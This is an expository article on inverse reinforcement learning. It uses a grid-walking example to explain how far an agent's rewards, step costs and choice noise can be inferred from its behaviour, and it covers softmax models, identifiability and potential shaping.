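# Recovering a planning agent's internal values from its behaviour

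## Planning agents and the problem of inferring their values

A planning agent is a system that chooses what to do by comparing the expected consequences of different courses of action. A commuter comparing two train routes is a planning agent, and so is a chess program. The comparison depends on how much the agent values each outcome, what penalty it assigns to each step, and how much it discounts delayed rewards. An outside observer sees only the agent's choices and has to infer these internal quantities from them.

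Machine learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns numbers to what happens according to the agent's objective, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Economists who study sequences of choices and engineers who study control systems have worked on the same task under other names. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical cases in which nobody has a record of the rewards: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how doctors trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

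Some of the hidden quantities can be inferred from an agent's choices, but others cannot, whatever method is used. To see why, we first consider how the quantities produce the choices.

### The Markov decision process

Nearly all work on this problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$ from the set available there. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

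The two-goal walker, a small example used throughout, moves on a grid of squares and can step in four directions. Each step takes it to the next square in the chosen direction, but a step against the edge leaves it in place. Goals A and B are worth $R_A$ and $R_B$ and lie $d_A$ and $d_B$ moves away by the shortest route. Each move has reward $-c$, except that the move that enters a goal has reward $R_A - c$ or $R_B - c$ and ends the walk. The interesting case is when the better goal is farther away. An observer has the map and watches the moves, but does not know $R_A$, $R_B$, $c$ or $\gamma$.

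A policy is the agent's rule for acting, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from there if it follows its policy. A state's value can differ from its reward. The square next to goal B gives the walker no reward, but its value may be high because goal B is one move away.

Values obey a recursion that Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s. In words, a state is worth what the next step brings plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads. In symbols, with $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards,

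$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For an agent that always does the best thing open to it, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour, and it has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at $V^*$ reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated applications bring all guesses to the same answer. The rewards, transitions and discount factor therefore determine how much each state is worth to the agent. Ambiguity arises only when inferring rewards from behaviour. An action can look good because it brings reward now or because it leads to reward later, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability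 in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating the two as the fundamental difficulty of the inverse problem.

### Three models of how values become behaviour

Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour also requires an assumption about how the agent turns values into actions, called a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most IRL algorithms rely on one of three such models.

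The oldest model of the agent's choices is exact optimality, in which the agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$. Usually each state has one best action, so the agent takes it every time it returns to that state. An observer learns which action is best but gets no direct evidence of how much better it is than the others. The model also doesn't fit most real data, because people do different things in what looks like the same state.

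Softmax choice over optimal action values lets the agent err, and makes large errors rarer than small ones:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimality. IRL researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational. The model is slightly odd because $Q^*$ is the value of an action when all later actions are optimal, so an agent that can err at every step plans as if it will never err again.

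Entropy-regularised planning removes that oddity by making randomness part of what the agent wants. Entropy, $H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how spread out the agent's choices are: it is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it picks evenly. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of $r(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s))$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The best policy is again a softmax, with $1/\alpha$ in the place of $\beta$, but it runs over different values:

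$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big).$$

The logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum. It is slightly larger than the maximum, and the difference grows with the number of good options in the next state.

The two softmax models look alike, but the difference between them affects what an observer infers about an agent's values. Suppose three routes bring the same total reward, and ignore discounting. At a first fork, one way leads into a corridor, which is a single route, and the other leads to a second fork, where two routes begin. A Boltzmann-rational agent sees equal values at the first fork, so it takes the corridor half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. For an entropy-regularised agent, the second fork is worth an extra $\alpha \log 2$, which makes the odds two to one in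 its favour, so the agent takes each route a third of the time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the Boltzmann model's tilt towards paths with few branches "label bias". An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality while watching the entropy-regularised agent would wrongly conclude that it found extra reward beyond the second fork.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people, at least as economists describe them, want to act at random. Skalse and Abate defend the bonus for randomness as a rough stand-in for caution. Their example is a traveller who can take a direct train, or a route that is slightly faster but turns out slower if a connection fails. Someone who knows that they make mistakes may well prefer the direct train.

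Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent likes randomness. They assume that it always takes the best action, but that each action's reward includes a small private shock, such as a passing mood or circumstance, that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the choices look random to the observer and follow a softmax. Kang proves that when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, this agent has the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories as the randomness-seeking agent with $\alpha = 1$. An observer therefore cannot tell from any amount of recorded behaviour whether an agent is decisive with changing tastes or has fixed tastes and likes variety.

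### Where the question came from

The inverse question predates its study in machine learning. In *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked control engineers' version of it, which was to find all the performance indices for which a given control law (the engineering term for a policy) is optimal. He already expected that more than one index could fit. He solved the problem for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a single control variable and quadratic costs.

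How much an observer can learn from an inferred objective depends on which objectives the observer considers. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if a quadratic cost may include a term that multiplies state by control, then every linear system with simple (nondynamic) feedback is optimal for some cost of that kind. An observer therefore learns nothing about such a controller from the fact that it optimises a cost of this kind, since all of them do.

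Economists took up the question in the 1970s. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices between discrete options to sequences of choices, where each decision affects later situations. The version with private shocks comes from this work. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper in the proceedings of a learning theory conference. Its reference list includes Rust and Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on firms' demand for labour, so the link to econometrics was there from the start.

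The first algorithms came two years later, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The paper first characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then proposed ways to choose one. Choosing is necessary because many reward functions fit the behaviour of an exactly optimal agent. If every action everywhere earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal. A reward function that gives 1 when the agent does what it was observed to do and 0 otherwise also fits perfectly. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but nothing in the behaviour supports it, and the agent's real reward function may be one of those it rules out.

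### What it means to identify a value

A parameter is identifiable if, under the assumed behavioural model, unlimited data on behaviour would leave only one possible value for it. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of values, such as a range, or fix only its ratio to another parameter. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer can see. Kang's two agents are observationally equivalent.

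Skalse and Abate formalise the idea by treating a behavioural model as a function that maps each reward function to a policy. The model divides all possible reward functions into cells, each containing the functions that produce the same policy. An observer who knows the policy perfectly can identify the cell that contains the true reward function, but can't distinguish that function from others in the same cell.

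Counting shows how large the cells can be. On a five-by-five grid where the walk ends at the two goals, the walker has 23 squares to move from and four moves at each, so a reward function with a separate number for every square and move has 92 entries. The policy has four probabilities per square, but only three are free because they must add up to one, which gives 69 free numbers in total. Even an observer who knows $\gamma$ and the softmax constant exactly is therefore 23 numbers short of determining the reward function. Cao and colleagues give the general form of this argument for entropy-regularised agents. They show that one number per state is left undetermined, and that these numbers can be taken to be the values of the states.

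The walker example avoids most of this by assuming that the reward function has only three unknowns, $R_A$, $R_B$ and $c$, and that the walker has no preferences about particular squares. Researchers do the same with real data when they assume that reward is a weighted sum of a few listed features. The assumption is often reasonable, but readers may think the data alone support conclusions that also depend on it.

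So a parameter is identifiable only relative to several things the observer supplies. The first is a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, point out that observed behaviour can be split into a reward function and a planning procedure in more than one way. A walker that heads for A may want A and plan well, or want to avoid A and plan perversely. An observer would reject the second explanation for a person walking to a café, but only by relying on a belief that did not come from watching the walk.

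An observer's inferences also depend on which situations the agent is seen in. If an exactly optimal agent always starts from the same square of a grid, the observer sees one path and learns nothing about what the agent would do elsewhere. Random behaviour helps because an entropy-regularised agent takes every action with some positive probability. If every square can be reached from every other, it will eventually try every move from every square.

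Whether ambiguity about the reward function matters also depends on the purpose of the inference, which people tend to forget. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose policy does nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, although the algorithm may never recover that function. This is enough for someone who wants a robot to copy a skill, but not for someone who wants to know what the expert cares about. In Skalse and Abate's terms, ambiguity is harmless for a purpose if all the reward functions in a cell lead to the same answer to the question being asked.

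Cao and colleagues separate failure in practice from failure in principle by dividing the problem into two tasks. The first is to estimate the policy by counting, for example, the fraction of visits to a square on which the walker stepped left. If the true probability is one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 visits and half a point after 10,000. The second task is to infer the reward function from the policy. This can fail even when the policy is known exactly, and observing more walks will not supply the 23 missing numbers.

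A quantity may be identifiable in principle but depend on a move that the agent makes only once in ten thousand visits to a state, so no study of practical size would measure it well. More data of the same kind will narrow the range of estimates in this case, but not if the quantity is unidentifiable in principle. A single number in a program's output doesn't show whether the data determine the quantity, since the program may have chosen that number by a tie-break like Ng and Russell's.

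### Why a good fit is not enough

Even when all the reward functions in a cell produce the same behaviour, it matters which is the true one, mostly because people want to predict what the agent will do when something changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to infer rewards at all. A copied policy can become useless after a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, whereas the reward function still applies. The Lucas critique in economics is a version of the same argument. Robert Lucas observed in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will be misleading about the new ones.

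Danish car taxes show why it matters to infer preferences accurately. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past data contain almost no examples of a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under different taxes. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Because these outcomes were computed rather than observed, they can be no more reliable than the estimated preferences.

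Arora and Doshi's argument holds for the agent's true reward function. It need not hold for one that merely fits. Take an entropy-regularised walker with $\alpha = 1$, record its policy $\pi$, and propose that its reward for each move is $\log \pi(a|s)$. Rawat and Rust use this trivial estimate as a warning. It fits perfectly: with these rewards the soft value of every square comes out as $\log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$, and the best policy is $\pi$ itself. (The gap between this reward function and the true one is a case of potential shaping, a change of rewards that leaves optimal behaviour as it was.)

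If a wall now blocks the walker's usual route to goal B, the proposed reward function still yields the old policy. This is because the layout of the grid affects the calculation only through the values of the squares that a move leads to, and those values are all still zero. An observer who trusts the function will therefore expect the walker to step into the wall as often as it used to step through the gap. A walker that plans and knows about the wall will instead go around it or settle for goal A.

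Less obvious cases have the same defect as $\log \pi$, which few people would seriously propose. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward function is used only in the environment it was inferred from, and that none of the models can guarantee a safe transfer to a new one.

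## Value differences and the randomness of choice

A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their values. If both goals on the walker's grid became worth 50 more, the walker would choose as before, because it collects the extra 50 whichever goal it reaches. An observer watching an agent that never errs can learn only which option is better, but if the agent errs more often when the values are close, the observer can also infer the size of the difference relative to the agent's tendency to err.

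### What an exactly optimal agent reveals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the basic result for agents that never err. It attaches rewards to states, so the unknown reward function is a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $\pi$ be the observed policy, with one action for each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. The values under $\pi$ satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

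The policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better action than the one $\pi$ takes there. Since being in a state earns the same reward whatever the agent does next, actions can differ only in the expected value of the state they lead to. The condition is therefore

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality per state. An observer who knows the map, the policy and $\gamma$ can compute everything here except $R$, so each inequality is a linear constraint on the rewards. On the walker's five-by-five grid, the three unused moves at each of the 23 squares give 69 constraints. Together they mark out a region of reward functions, and every point in the region explains the behaviour equally well.

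Constant reward always lies in that region. If every state earns the same reward $k$, then every state is worth $k/(1-\gamma)$, all actions have the same expected value, and each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$, whatever $\pi$ is. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that watching the agent in more environments never rules out constant reward, because an indifferent agent may act exactly as one with strong preferences would. They therefore do not require an algorithm to recognise indifference, since one guaranteed to do so would misjudge agents that have preferences.

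An observer could require the inequalities to be strict, which assumes that the agent's action was the only best one. This rules out constant rewards but helps very little, because if some $R$ satisfies the strict inequalities, so does $R/1000$, and an agent with those rewards is almost indifferent between its actions.

Amin and Singh prove more generally that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars. The addition has no effect on the optimal policies in their setting because the agent collects rewards forever. The walker's route ends, so a bonus on every move would favour longer routes, and a bonus of 2 per move would cancel a penalty of 2 per move.

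### Solving the two-goal walker

Suppose that the walker doesn't discount. (A discounting walker could favour near goals even if steps cost it nothing.) Walking to A by the shortest route brings $R_A - c\,d_A$ in total, and walking to B brings $R_B - c\,d_B$. The walker therefore picks A when

$$\frac{R_A - R_B}{c} > d_A - d_B.$$

The right-hand side is the detour, the number of extra steps to A. The left-hand side is the critical detour, at which the walker would switch to B. If A is worth 10, B is worth 3 and the step cost is 2, the critical detour is $(10 - 3)/2 = 3.5$ steps, so the walker goes to A when the detour is 3 steps and to B when it is 4. Because detours come in whole steps, the observer learns only that the ratio of the value difference to the step cost lies between 3 and 4.

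Each step changes the walker's distance to each goal by one, so while the goals stay fixed, the detours from different starting squares are either all odd or all even. If the walker chooses A when the detour is 2 steps and B when it is 4, an observer can conclude only that the ratio lies between 2 and 4, unless they move a goal to test a detour of 3.

Two goals worth 107 and 100 produce the same choices as two goals worth −90 and −97, since both pairs differ by 7. A walker that has to keep moving until it reaches a goal will head for the less bad of two bad goals, so an observer can't tell from its choices whether it likes either.

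This changes if the walker can end the walk by staying put, at a value of 0. Goal B is then worth the trip only if $R_B > c\,d_B$. With $R_B = 3$ and $c = 2$, the walker sets out for B from one step away but stays put at two steps, provided A is too far away to be worth the trip. The observer can conclude that $R_B/c$ lies between 1 and 2. Adding the range for the difference puts $R_A/c$ between 4 and 6; its true value is 5. Goals worth 107 and 100 no longer fit, because a walker with those values would set out for B from anywhere on the grid.

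Even with the opt-out, the observer can't infer an absolute value. If staying put were worth $k$ to the walker, the same choices would show only that $(R_B - k)/c$ lies between 1 and 2. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) say that domain knowledge may make zero a reasonable value for an outside option. Zero would be a poor choice here if the walker enjoys resting.

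### What errors add

Now let the walker choose by softmax between two options, walking to A and walking to B, each by a shortest route. The log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta(R_A - R_B) - \beta c\,(d_A - d_B).$$

With the same rewards and $\beta = 0.5$, the log-odds of picking A are 3.5 minus the detour. At a detour of 2, the log-odds are 1.5, so the walker picks A with probability 0.82. The probability falls to 0.62 at a detour of 3 and 0.38 at a detour of 4.

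An observer who has estimated the log-odds at two detours can draw a straight line through them. The intercept is $\beta(R_A - R_B) = 3.5$, and the line falls by $\beta c = 1$ with each extra step. Dividing the intercept by the drop per step gives a critical detour of exactly 3.5, whereas the faultless walker's choices only placed it between 3 and 4. The errors make this more precise estimate possible because their frequency depends on the size of the value difference. Skalse and Abate prove the general result that a softmax is unchanged if and only if the same constant is added to all the values. If $\beta$ is known, the choice probabilities in a state therefore determine every difference between the action values there.

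The observer needs to see the agent in varied situations. Watching a walker only at a detour of 2 gives the observer one number, 1.5, which many combinations of intercept and slope would produce. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that when rewards have many components, the differences between the options on offer have to span the whole space of components.

The observer also has to see some errors. If $\beta$ were 5 instead of 0.5, the walker would pick the worse goal about 7 times in 1,000 at a detour of 3, and an observer of 100 walks would have a roughly even chance of seeing no errors. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that the sizes of value differences stop affecting choice as the noise vanishes. The observer can then infer only inequalities again.

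### Reward scale and inverse temperature

The intercept and slope are two numbers, but the formula has three unknowns: $R_A - R_B$, $c$ and $\beta$. If all the rewards are doubled, so that the goals are worth 20 and 6 and each step subtracts 4, and $\beta$ is halved to 0.25, the log-odds are still 3.5 minus the detour. The opt-out adds a third number, since the log-odds of walking to B over staying put are 1.5 minus the distance to B. The observer then knows that $\beta R_A = 5$, $\beta R_B = 1.5$ and $\beta c = 1$, but these three equations have four unknowns, $R_A$, $R_B$, $c$ and $\beta$.

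This failure is one of principle, so observing more walks doesn't help. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that choices identify only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale, and calls any claim about the right temperature vacuous until the scale is fixed. The same is true of entropy-regularised planning, where doubling both the rewards and the weight $\alpha$ on entropy doubles every soft value but leaves the policy unchanged.

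*The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) illustrates the problem with two examples. A person choosing between two options may value them at 0.51 and 0.49 and have a high $\beta$, or value them at 0.99 and 0.01 and have a low one. If $\beta = 49$ in the first case and $\beta = 1$ in the second, the log-odds are 0.98 in both, and the person takes the better option 73% of the time.

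Researchers deal with this by fixing the scale. van der Laan and colleagues set the temperature $1/\beta$ to 1, which would give the walker goals worth 5 and 1.5 and a step cost of 1. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, instead require the sizes of an agent's main preference weights to add up to 1. A rule like this would give the walker values of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, with $\beta = 7.5$. Both descriptions predict the walker's choices equally well.

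Errors arise when an observer treats the chosen scale as a measured one. The basic model of how people rate or rank AI outputs sets $\beta$ to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). An observer who did this with the walker would report a value difference of 3.5 and a step cost of 1, half the true figures. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes how assuming the wrong temperature in games between several agents likewise changes the scale of all the recovered rewards. The ratios between the rewards remain correct.

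### When the noise is not softmax

Everything we learn from the walker's errors depends on softmax describing them correctly. Alternatively, the walker may have lapses of attention, picking a goal at random with probability $\epsilon$ and choosing as usual otherwise. The survey mentions an early use of this idea in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues assumed that people's answers follow softmax 90% of the time and are completely random otherwise.

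The table gives the probability of choosing A for three walkers, all with goals worth 10 and 3 and a step cost of 2.

| Detour to A (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Always best, with 36% lapses | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Softmax, β = 0.5, with 10% lapses | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

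At a detour of 2, the first two walkers are indistinguishable. An observer who assumed softmax would read the second walker's 0.82 as a moderate preference for A, but that walker errs 18% of the time however much better one option is. The observer could therefore tell the two apart by watching them at other detours.

The third walker causes more trouble because its choices look so much like those of a softmax chooser. Suppose the observer sees it only at detours of 0 and 2 and ignores lapses. The log-odds there are 2.49 and 1.30, and a line through them puts the critical detour at 4.2 steps instead of 3.5. The observer would expect the walker to favour A at a detour of 4, but it favours B. So ignoring lapses can distort the inferred ratio between rewards as well as their scale.

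This problem arises in vision experiments. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) cites Wichmann and Hill's warning that ignoring lapses can dramatically change the fitted parameters. Its three observers lapsed on an estimated 1% to 3% of trials, and using separate lapse rates instead of averaged ones did not significantly change the main estimates.

The remedy is to estimate the lapse rate together with the preferences. Abels and colleagues do this for language models playing games in which their own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They created 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times to measure how much a model's choices vary when nothing else changes, with the other 400 adding variety. Lapses are easiest to see when one option is far better than the other, because softmax predicts almost no errors there.

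Pitis also suggests adding or removing an option and checking whether the odds between two others change. Under softmax they don't. If the walker is three steps from A and one from B, and staying put is added as an option, the softmax walker still chooses A over B by about 4.5 to 1. The walker that picks the best option except when it lapses, 36% of the time, now spreads its lapses over three options, so its odds of choosing A over B rise from about 4.6 to 6.3.

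The odds can also shift for reasons unrelated to lapses, because softmax counts near-duplicates as separate options. In Pitis's example, ten of eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of one another, and softmax gives the remaining reply only a 9% chance. Similarly, if A lies two squares across and two up, the walker has six shortest routes to it, but only one to a goal four squares away in a straight line. If the walker applied softmax to individual routes, its log-odds for A would increase by $\log 6 \approx 1.8$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an observer who thought it was choosing between goals would overestimate A's value by 3.6, which is more than B's entire value. The problem is worse on real roads. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that analysts don't see which paths a traveller considered, and that leaving some out can bias the estimates.

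### Noise that varies between situations

A constant $\beta$ is also an assumption. Suppose fog covers part of the grid and lowers the walker's $\beta$ to 0.25 there. At a detour of 2, the log-odds of choosing A fall from 1.5 to 0.75. An observer who assumed that $\beta$ was constant could explain the drop by a step cost of 2.75 in fog instead of 2.

Observing choices at a second detour length, such as 0, separates the two explanations. With no detour, step costs cancel out, so the costly-steps explanation predicts log-odds of 3.5 and a 97% chance of choosing A. If the fog only adds noise, all log-odds halve, and the chance of choosing A falls to 85%. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives the general condition for softmax with noise that changes over time. Changes in the noise may strengthen or weaken all preferences together, but must not alter their relative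 intensities.

That test works only if every pair of options is equally hard to compare, and some pairs may be harder than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) contrasts softmax, which attributes all variation in choice probabilities to value differences, with models in which the difficulty of comparison also varies from pair to pair. If difficulty can vary without limit, a 0.82 probability of choosing A shows only that the agent values A more than the other option, not by how much.

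The paper also tests a less drastic explanation, that people differ from one another, and finds that this alone accounts well for the observed departures from the standard model. Differences between people can look like randomness when their choices are pooled. Suppose no walker in a crowd ever errs, but 97% have a critical detour above 0, 92% above 1, 82% above 2, and so on along the first row of the table. Their pooled choices match the softmax walker's exactly, although no walker chooses at random. Following each walker separately would reveal this at once.

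Measures of risk aversion are particularly sensitive to the treatment of noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* discusses a problem that Apesteguia and Ballester identified in 2018. In a common model, the value difference between a gamble and a safer option shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. With $\beta$ fixed, an extremely risk-averse agent would choose almost at random, and so would take the gamble more often than a moderately risk-averse one. One observed frequency can therefore fit two different levels of risk aversion. However, *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) estimated individuals' risk aversion with constant and with varying noise, and the two sets of estimates matched well for all of its five models except the one based on expected utility.

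### Comparing the strength of two agents' preferences

An agent that chooses a goal more often than another agent does not necessarily value it more. Suppose a second walker has log-odds of 7 minus twice the detour. At a detour of 2, it chooses A 95% of the time, against 82% for the first walker. The second walker may have the same rewards and twice the $\beta$, which would only make its choices more consistent. Both walkers have a critical detour of 3.5, so they would give up the same number of steps for the better goal.

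The names researchers give $\beta$ reflect this ambiguity. *MixDPO* (2026), a method for training language models on people's preferences, treats $\beta$ as the strength of those preferences. Abels and colleagues call it decision precision and keep it separate from what the agent values. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) lets the spread of choices depend on characteristics such as age, and in one example describes younger decision makers as having less distinct preferences. The same pattern would appear if younger people cared as much as older ones but chose less carefully.

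Amin and Singh treat differences of scale as differences in units, which an observer can ignore. That is reasonable for a single agent, whose choices are the same in any units. But ignoring scale doesn't help someone decide which of two walkers should get goal A when only one can have it. Adding or comparing the walkers' rewards requires a common unit, which can't be determined from their choices.

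An outside assumption can separate a difference in values from a difference in the randomness of choice. If both walkers dislike steps equally, the steeper slope means the second has twice the $\beta$, and the two value the goals alike. If both have the same $\beta$, the second cares twice as much about everything, including steps. The survey of human feedback makes a similar point about the people who rate AI outputs, that estimating each person's reliability requires a calibration reward, a set of values the researcher already knows. Watching the walkers in other environments wouldn't show which assumption is right, because both predict the same choices everywhere, but another kind of evidence, such as response times, might.

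## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

If an observer assumes the scale of a softmax agent's rewards, they can work out every difference between the action values in a state from its behaviour, but they can't infer the rewards themselves. This is because each action value is the sum of an immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. If one part rises and the other falls by the same amount, the agent behaves as before.

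### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of changes that have this effect, known as potential shaping. Attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. Whenever the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$, add to its reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, one ordinary square on the walker's grid could have a potential of 5 and every other square 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The walker gains 4.5 when it enters the square and loses 5 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 4.5 at the time of entry and cancels the gain. If the square is at the edge of the grid, the walker can stay there by repeatedly stepping against the edge, but it loses 0.5 each time. If it stays forever, these losses also add up to 4.5 at the time of entry and cancel the gain.

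The same cancellation happens along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Each state in the middle contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign on entry and once with a minus sign on exit, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a bounded function of the state and $\gamma < 1$ is the discount factor. Over a path of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total discounted reward changes by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the path goes on forever, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and the total for every path from $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. All action values in a state therefore change by the same amount, which affects neither the best action nor the softmax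 probabilities.

In a task that ends, the final states need a potential of zero for shaping to leave behaviour unchanged. A potential of 5 on goal A would make A more attractive, because the walker never leaves A and so the 5 is never subtracted. In a task that never ends, a potential of $k$ on every state subtracts $(1-\gamma)k$ from every reward. The constant shift that Amin and Singh found harmless is therefore a special case of potential shaping.

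Ng and colleagues were interested in training agents. Trainers often add small rewards for progress, which can go wrong. Suppose the walker, with a penalty of 2 per step and no discounting, gets a bonus of 5 for each step towards goal A. Stepping towards A and back gives a net reward of $5 - 4 = 1$, so the walker can do better by going back and forth forever than by arriving. A potential that rises by 5 with each step towards A would prevent this by also subtracting 5 for each step back. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They prove that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. Trainers can therefore use potentials freely, but for the same reason an observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its rewards contain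 them.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

Potential shaping shows how to turn one suitable reward function into others. For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues describe the complete set. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, the entropy weight $\alpha$ and the policy $\pi$, which gives every action a positive probability. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the agent's best policy and $v$ its value function:

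$$r_v(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

So the observer cannot learn from the policy how much each state is worth to the agent. If $v = 0$ everywhere, only $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ is left, which is the trivial estimate that Rawat and Rust warn about. The other two terms are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the possible next states.

The proof starts from a property of the agent's policy: $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ equals the soft value of the action minus the value of the state. Writing out the soft value gives

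$$\alpha\log\pi(a|s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the formula above, with $V$ in place of $v$. A policy and a value function together therefore allow only one reward function.

It remains to show that an agent with the rewards $r_v$ really has the value function $v$. Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the agent's actual value in state $s$ and $v(s)$, divided by $\alpha$. Substituting $r_v$ into the recursion for soft values gives

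$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

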